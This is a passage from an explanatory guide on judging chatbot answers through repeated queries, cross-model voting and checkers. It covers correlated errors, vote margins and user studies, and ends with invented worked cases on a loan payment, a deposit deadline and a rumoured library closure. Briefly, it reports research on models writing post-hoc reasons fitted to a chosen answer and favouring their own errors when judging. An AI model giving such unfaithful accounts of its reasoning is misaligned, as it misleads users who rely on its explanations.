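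The size of the majority still matters. In an ideal panel, opposing votes cancel out, and each remaining vote multiplies the odds by p/q. With 14 members who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall. But a vote of 8 to 6 leaves only two votes after cancellation, so starting from even odds, the majority's answer has odds of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84.5%. Two such advisers who agreed would provide the same evidence. It is therefore reasonable to trust a majority less after a narrow vote.

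A split among chatbots gives a user more reason for doubt, because their errors are correlated and a split suggests that the question is hard. The table compares five ideal chatbots with five in Liu's model, using the error correlation of 0.47 that he measured between model families. In both cases, each chatbot answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly.

| Vote | Independent: how often | Independent: majority right | Correlated: how often | Correlated: majority right |
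|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% | 99.9% | 65% | 92% |
| 4–1 | 42% | 98.5% | 19% | 71% |
| 3–2 | 26% | 80% | 15% | 57% |

The correlated chatbots disagree about half as often, but when they do, the majority answer is much less likely to be right. Even a four-to-one majority is right less often than a single chatbot is on an average question. The real panels that Kohli and Liu tested were also right much less often when they split than when they were unanimous.

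Sasahara and colleagues give an example in which uneven difficulty makes a majority less reliable. If 14 advisers are right 51% of the time on half of the questions and 89% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is 70%, and their majority is right 76% of the time. If they were right 70% of the time on every question, their majority would be right 93.8% of the time.

#### The 80% boundary

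As an ideal panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. The correct majority does so faster if members are right more than 80% of the time, and the split does if they are right less often than that. Each additional member multiplies the chance of unanimity by roughly p, the chance that a member is right, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq), where q = 1 − p. These factors are equal when p = 4q, so p is 80%.

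When accuracy is below 80%, there is always a panel size at which a visible split is at least as likely as a correct majority. The smallest such panel has 6 members at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. At 80% accuracy or above, no such panel size exists.

Majorities don't become unreliable at this boundary, since a panel can be split and still have a correct majority. With 14 members at 70% accuracy, this happens on about 89% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues offer the boundary as a reference point for designers deciding how to present the answers of large panels. It makes little difference to someone comparing three chatbots, because three votes can't put two on each side.

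### When chatbots disagree too little

The same formula can reveal dependence. If a panel splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, its members may be making the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a dissent deficit.

One simulation used panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers split visibly on 95% of questions, weakly dependent ones on about 83%, and more strongly dependent ones on 63%. The danger is that unanimous mistakes replace some of the missing splits. All 14 independent advisers would be wrong about once in 20 million questions, but the weakly dependent ones were all wrong about once in 2,000, and the more strongly dependent ones once in 66.

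Someone who regularly uses three chatbots can compare how often they disagree with how often independent chatbots would. If the chatbots are independent and each right 80% of the time, they should disagree on 48% of yes/no questions. If they disagreed on only 5 of the last 50, the user has probably asked easy questions, or the chatbots share errors. The user can't tell which from the disagreement rate alone. They would also need to know each chatbot's accuracy on easy and hard questions separately, and measuring that requires correct answers to check against.

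Yang and Wang's results are ambiguous in the same way. Two independent models that were each right 70% of the time would disagree on at least 42% of questions, but none of the pairs with accuracies above 60% disagreed that often. Either shared errors or a mixture of easy and hard questions could explain this.

Dependence doesn't always reduce disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues constructed a panel of four chatbots with positively correlated errors that splits two to two on 40% of questions, compared with 26% for an independent panel. They treat a split rate above or below the independent rate as evidence of dependence, once question difficulty and unequal accuracy are ruled out, and leave testing real panels to future work.

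### How people respond to a second opinion

A second opinion improves decisions if it makes people doubt wrong answers without making them doubt too many right ones. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this with 428 people who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdicts, 15 of which were right. Three of the four groups also saw a second opinion from a person who had judged the reviews separately.

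People who saw second opinions followed wrong AI advice less often (less overreliance) but rejected right advice more often (more underreliance). When the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the rise in underreliance applied to more cases. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly. At these rates, second opinions would make people more accurate only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

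Even these second opinions contradicted 18% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the AI gave 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, a participant would see an average of 2.7 mistaken objections and 2 justified ones. When the first adviser is more accurate, a larger share of the objections to its answers will be mistaken.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu, Wang and Yin told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. All four groups that saw second opinions rejected the first AI's correct advice more often, and two of those groups made significantly less accurate decisions than people who saw only the first AI's advice. However, human workers supplied all the second opinions, including those labelled as AI, and real models might disagree with different answers.

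The most encouraging result comes from a third experiment, in which participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Thirty-one people asked at least once for the opinion of someone who usually agreed with the AI. They followed the AI's wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who couldn't ask, and they didn't reject its right advice significantly more often. The 44 people whose second opinions usually contradicted the AI also followed its wrong advice less often, but they rejected its right advice more often.

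People may have asked for an opinion when they already had reason to doubt the AI. Those in the first group asked on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right, but this gap is small and the statistical evidence for it was weak. The groups were also small, and participants chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have differed from the comparison group in unmeasured ways.

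### How people respond to inconsistent answers

Lee and colleagues studied a situation similar to pressing "regenerate" on a chatbot's answer. They gave 252 people one, two or three passages, based on ChatGPT's answers, about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

When every passage people saw contradicted their first answer, they switched answers in 54 of 57 cases. When three passages split two to one against their first answer, they switched in 38 of 54. The split made people more cautious, but it didn't help them tell a right majority from a wrong one. They switched to the majority's answer in 27 of 38 cases when it was right and in 11 of 16 when it was wrong. The wrong-majority group is very small, but the pattern was the same with second opinions on film reviews.

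People thought the AI was less capable when its passages were inconsistent. Lee and colleagues report that inconsistency improved comprehension among people who read two passages, but not among those who read three. Average comprehension scores were similar with and without inconsistency, and the benefit appears only after statistically adjusting for factors such as how many of the passages were right and which came first. Some participants said the conflict had made them stop and think.

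In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single answer from GPT-4 and sets of ten answers to the same question. The number of answers had no significant overall effect on trust, but such a small study could easily have missed one. In interviews, people interpreted variation in opposite ways. One participant who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that varied answers about the invention of the light bulb showed how much the model knew. A third, who got the same main answer every time, said they "wouldn't even check Google".

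People don't always react to disagreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, but seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions.

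Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether its two assessments agreed or not. Participants were therefore right to ignore the conflict, but the agreement should not have reassured them. They also received one overall recommendation each time, which may have seemed to resolve any conflict. Someone who consults two separate chatbots has to resolve the conflict themselves. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, split panels made people less willing to follow the majority but did not reliably make them more accurate.

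None of these experiments asked people to compare current chatbots' answers, which are longer and more persuasive than a one-word verdict on a film review. The reasons given in those answers might help people work out which one is right, or might make the wrong one harder to reject.

### Showing all the answers, a vote or a merged answer

A product that consults several models can show every answer, count the votes, or merge the answers into one. The logic puzzle that Swoopes and colleagues used shows how much this choice can matter. Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and each has a brother. The question is who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers in one set began by naming Keira.

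A vote count would be 8 to 2 for the wrong answer, and a merged answer might include only Keira. But five of the eight answers that began with Keira later contradicted their own first sentence with the claim that her brother must be younger than she is. Someone who read all ten answers could notice this without any expertise.

Reading ten answers carefully takes time, and most people won't do it. Swoopes and colleagues tried to make it easier by highlighting similar sentences in the same colour, but found no significant effect on how demanding the task felt to people.

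A vote count is quick to read and shows how large the majority is, but it gives related models a vote each. If three of four chatbots run on the same model, a count of 3 to 1 may mean only that two models disagree. Grouping the votes by model family would show this.

A merged answer is the easiest to use but can hide the most disagreement. In the ideal panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right more than 99.99% of the time, while an answer that wins 8 to 6 is right 84.5% of the time. If the product doesn't show the vote, the two answers look the same. Notes on where the models differed, like those in Perplexity's Model Council, help only if the merging model detects each conflict and describes it fairly.

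Sasahara and colleagues propose an experiment to compare three displays: the separate verdicts, the verdicts with the vote margin and a confidence estimate, and a merged answer with a confidence estimate and an option to open the full set of verdicts. Each display would include an explanation of how much disagreement to expect from an ideal panel. The experiment would measure how accurate people's judgements are, whether they trust the panel the right amount, and how much effort they need to reconcile the answers.

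Telling users that good independent advisers often disagree is accurate, but it could mislead them because chatbots aren't independent. In the earlier example of five chatbots, a user who applied the figures for independent advisers would give a 4 to 1 majority a 98.5% chance of being right, while the correlated model gives it 71%. A product would need to base its explanation on how often the majority of its own models is right for each vote split.

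Sasahara and colleagues add that even when a product presents a merged answer, it should also show any minority answer that warns of a serious risk. Suppose four chatbots say a patient can start taking labetalol and a fifth warns that the drug can be dangerous for people with asthma. A patient with asthma loses very little by asking a pharmacist about the warning, but could be seriously harmed if the merged answer left it out.

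## Choosing and ordering the checks for one question

Someone with one question can ask the same chatbot again, ask a second one, have another chatbot check the answer, or do all three. Each check the answer passes is some reason for confidence, but all three can miss the same error, so each usually adds less than the one before.

### Why the results don't multiply

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right. An answer passes the first check if the chatbot repeats it, the second if another chatbot also gives it, and the third if a checker approves it. Suppose also that each check passes every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, only about 13 of the 200 wrong answers would pass all three (200 × 0.4³), and 98.4% of the answers that passed would be right.

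Now suppose that 50 of the wrong answers repeat a common misconception that gets past every check, and that each check independently passes 20% of the other 150. Each check still passes 40% of all the wrong answers, but about 51 now pass all three. The first check raises the share of right answers from 80% to 91%, the second to 93.5% and the third only to 94.0%. More checks of the same kind can't raise the share above 94.1%.

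Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. A wrong answer that gets past one check is more likely than other wrong answers to get past the next. In one example, an answer starts with even odds of being right, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. An answer that passes three checks is then right 91.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% if the checks were independent. After five checks, the figures are 95.3% and 99.8%. Han therefore recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding checks, though these figures come from assumed inputs, not tests of real chatbots. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that extra critics with the same blind spot can't reduce errors below a certain level.

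### Which check to run first

Asking a second chatbot is usually a better first check than asking the same one again. Either check can expose a guess, but a second chatbot can also expose an error that the first makes every time. Such errors are common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Repetition may be an even weaker check on chatbots that reason at length, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that a model's errors become more concentrated with reasoning switched on.

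Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two checks using ten answers for each. Two answers from each of five small models separated right answers from wrong ones better than ten answers from one model. Disagreement with other models was most informative when a model's own answers were nearly identical.

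A chatbot isn't an independent judge of its own work, even in a new chat. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model wrote them. The models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors.

*Unanimously Wrong* tested ways to make a small model change an answer it had given eight times. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers. Showing it passages retrieved to contradict its answer changed 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. Because right answers were far more common, this changed about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. If a chatbot changes its answer when given contrary evidence, the user should therefore read the evidence before accepting the new answer.

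### Adding chatbots only after a split

Liu tested a rule for deciding how many models to ask. Two models answer every question. If they agree, their answer is final. If they differ, two more models answer, and the most common answer is final.

| Questions | First two models alone | The rule | All four models | Questions that needed all four | Average number of models asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
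| GSM8K | 96.1% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 3% | 2.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 11% | 2.2 |
| AIME-2024 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 60% | 3.2 |
| AIME-2025 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 63% | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 31.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 70% | 3.4 |

The rule was as accurate as the full panel on all five sets, and asked fewer models.

But the rule's answer is almost guaranteed to match the full panel's, because if the first two of four models agree, the other two can at most produce a tie. The result shows that the rule saves effort, not that two matching answers are safe to accept. Liu doesn't report how often the answers accepted after two models were right. The rule accepts every error the first two models share, including those a third model would have exposed.

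Liu's formulas from earlier give an idea of how many errors that could be. If chatbots are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, the first two would agree on 830 of 1,000 yes/no questions and be wrong on 115 of those. A third would contradict them on 33 of the 115, but also on 52 of the 715 that they got right. If it agreed with them, the chance that they were right would rise by only about three percentage points.

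It is reasonable to stop after two matching answers when a question is low-stakes and has many possible answers. When a mistake would be serious, or chatbots are likely to give the same wrong answer, checking a source outside the chatbots is a better use of time than getting a third answer.

### Whether matching verdicts need matching reasons

Chatbots that give the same answer for different reasons might seem to have reached it independently. A March 2026 forum post, *Do Four LLMs Think Independently?*, tried to measure this with Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Grok. Each chatbot judged six claims, such as whether nuclear energy is a safe response to climate change, and listed three pieces of evidence for each verdict. All four gave identical verdicts on every claim, which the post counts as one vote. Their evidence overlapped by only about 14% on average, measured by shared words. Using that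 overlap in the Kish formula in place of the error correlation gives 2.83 votes.

Six claims is a very small sample, and neither number measures independence. Four independent and accurate chatbots would also agree on whether water boils at 100°C, so identical verdicts don't mean the chatbots should count as one vote. Using the formula requires knowing how often the chatbots are wrong together, which shared words don't reveal. Chatbots can also make up the evidence they cite, as acknowledged in the post.

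A larger study shows how misleading the second number can be. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the key clinical concepts behind each answer. Two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. However, when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%. By the forum post's method, four runs of a single model would count as 2.8 to 3.7 votes.

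A chatbot may also settle on an answer first and then write reasons to fit it, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls post-hoc reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that small models acting as judges gave substantially different explanations when researchers added a label to the input, even when the verdict stayed the same.

Bolla and colleagues removed each cited concept from the question and found that the answer changed only 23% of the time. The other concepts may still have influenced the answer, because if several symptoms point to the same disease, a sound diagnosis should survive the loss of one. Right answers did change less often than wrong ones.

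Even comparing reasons directly is little help in judging whether a shared answer is right. *Unanimously Wrong* measured whether the conclusions of a model's eight explanations supported one another. When used to tell right unanimous answers from wrong ones, this measure had an AUROC of 0.587 on one set of medical questions and 0.613 on another, where 0.5 is chance.

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, used four models and gave more weight to answers whose reasoning steps appeared in many of the 12 solutions to each question. This method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a plain vote. The gain was larger on the 5% of questions where the vote was tied. The method got 49.4% of these right, compared with 40.9% for a random choice between the tied answers, though even there the true gain could be close to zero.

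Reasons are more useful for finding something to check. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give an example in which three AI agents correctly choose atropine for a slow heartbeat but explain how it works in three incompatible ways. At least two of the explanations must be wrong, and a user can look up the mechanism in a pharmacology reference. In one tax question from Parulekar and colleagues, the solutions split six to six, and the wrong answer depended on miscalculating 28% of $33,217, which a user can check in seconds with a calculator.

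The three cases below use invented people, places and chatbot answers.

### A calculation: the monthly payment on a loan

A borrower wants to know the monthly payment on a five-year loan of $20,000 at 6% a year. One chatbot says $386.66 and another says $433.33. The borrower now knows that at least one answer is wrong, or that the chatbots read the question differently.

Liu's rule now calls for asking more chatbots, but a spreadsheet is quicker and doesn't share their errors. The formula =PMT(0.06/12, 60, -20000) gives $386.66. The second chatbot's working shows that its answer differs because it calculated interest on the full $20,000 for all five years, although the borrower repays the loan monthly.

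The spreadsheet settles the arithmetic, but its inputs could still be wrong. Dividing 6% by 12 assumes that the lender charges 0.5% a month. If 6% is instead the effective annual rate, which includes interest on interest, the payment is $385.18. Both chatbots could easily have made the same assumption, as Liu's four models did with a unit of energy. The loan agreement states which rate applies, and once the borrower has checked the rate, the term and any fees against it, they don't need to ask a chatbot anything more.

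The spreadsheet takes a minute, and it would have been worth doing even if both chatbots had said $386.66 at the start. When a chatbot has run the calculation in software, the spreadsheet is also better than asking for a third answer, because the borrower can see what went into the formula.

### Local law: the deadline for returning a deposit

A tenant has moved out and wants to know how long her landlord has to return the deposit.

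1. She asks two chatbots from different companies, naming her town and state. Both say 30 days. They are probably not guessing, and Liu's rule would have her stop here.

2. She considers how both could be wrong. Many web pages explain state law, but few explain one town's rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 such towns follow the state's 30-day rule and 40 have their own. If both chatbots give the state rule for all of the 60 and for 30 of the 40, their shared answer is right in 60 of 90 cases, or 67%. A third chatbot that had learned from the same pages would leave that figure unchanged.

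3. She asks each chatbot which section of the law sets the deadline, and opens that section on the state legislature's website. It says 30 days, unless a local ordinance sets a shorter period. The chatbots described a real law but left out an exception that may apply to her.

4. She finds the town's current code on its official website. It sets a deadline of 21 days, counted from the day the tenant provides a forwarding address. This breaks the dependence between the chatbots, because the code is the law itself and not another description of it.

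5. She gives both chatbots the text and the date on which she sent her address, and asks when the deadline falls. If they give the same date and she can count the days herself, she can stop. If they read the text differently, or the landlord disputes it, she needs a tenants' advice service or a lawyer.

Chatbots can misapply a text even when they have the right one. Parulekar and colleagues describe a question about whether Alice is related to Bob under a tax law that covers "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer". Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother and Bob is the taxpayer, so the answer is yes. But eight of the 12 solutions treated Alice as the taxpayer and said no. A majority vote would therefore give the wrong answer, but a reader without legal training can spot the mistake by putting the names into the sentence.

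### A recent event: a vote to close a library

A post says that a town council voted on Tuesday night to close the town's only library. A resident wants to know whether this is true before sharing the post.

| What the resident does | What comes back | What the resident learns |
|---|---|---|
| Asks two chatbots with web search what the council decided about the library | Both say it voted to close it, and they link to different sites | The claim has spread to at least two sites, but may have one origin |
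| Opens both links | Both articles use the same unusual phrase, and both credit the original post | The two answers add nothing to the post itself |
| Asks both chatbots to leave out those sites and any that rely on the post | One finds nothing, and the other links to a third copy | Neither chatbot has found an independent report |
| Looks for the council's own records | The agenda, published the week before, lists a review of opening hours, and the recording shows the council voting for that review | The post is false |

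Under Liu's rule, checking would have stopped after the first row, with the wrong answer. Asking more chatbots would probably have turned up more copies of the claim. Repeating the question with search switched off wouldn't have helped either, because the vote took place after the models' training.

The council published the agenda before the claim existed, so it can't be based on the post. But the agenda isn't enough by itself, since a council can change its plans during a meeting. The recording shows what the council decided, so the resident can stop checking after watching the vote.

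If there is no recording, the resident can ask the council's clerk or wait for the minutes. Until then, the claim is unconfirmed, and asking another chatbot is unlikely to confirm it.
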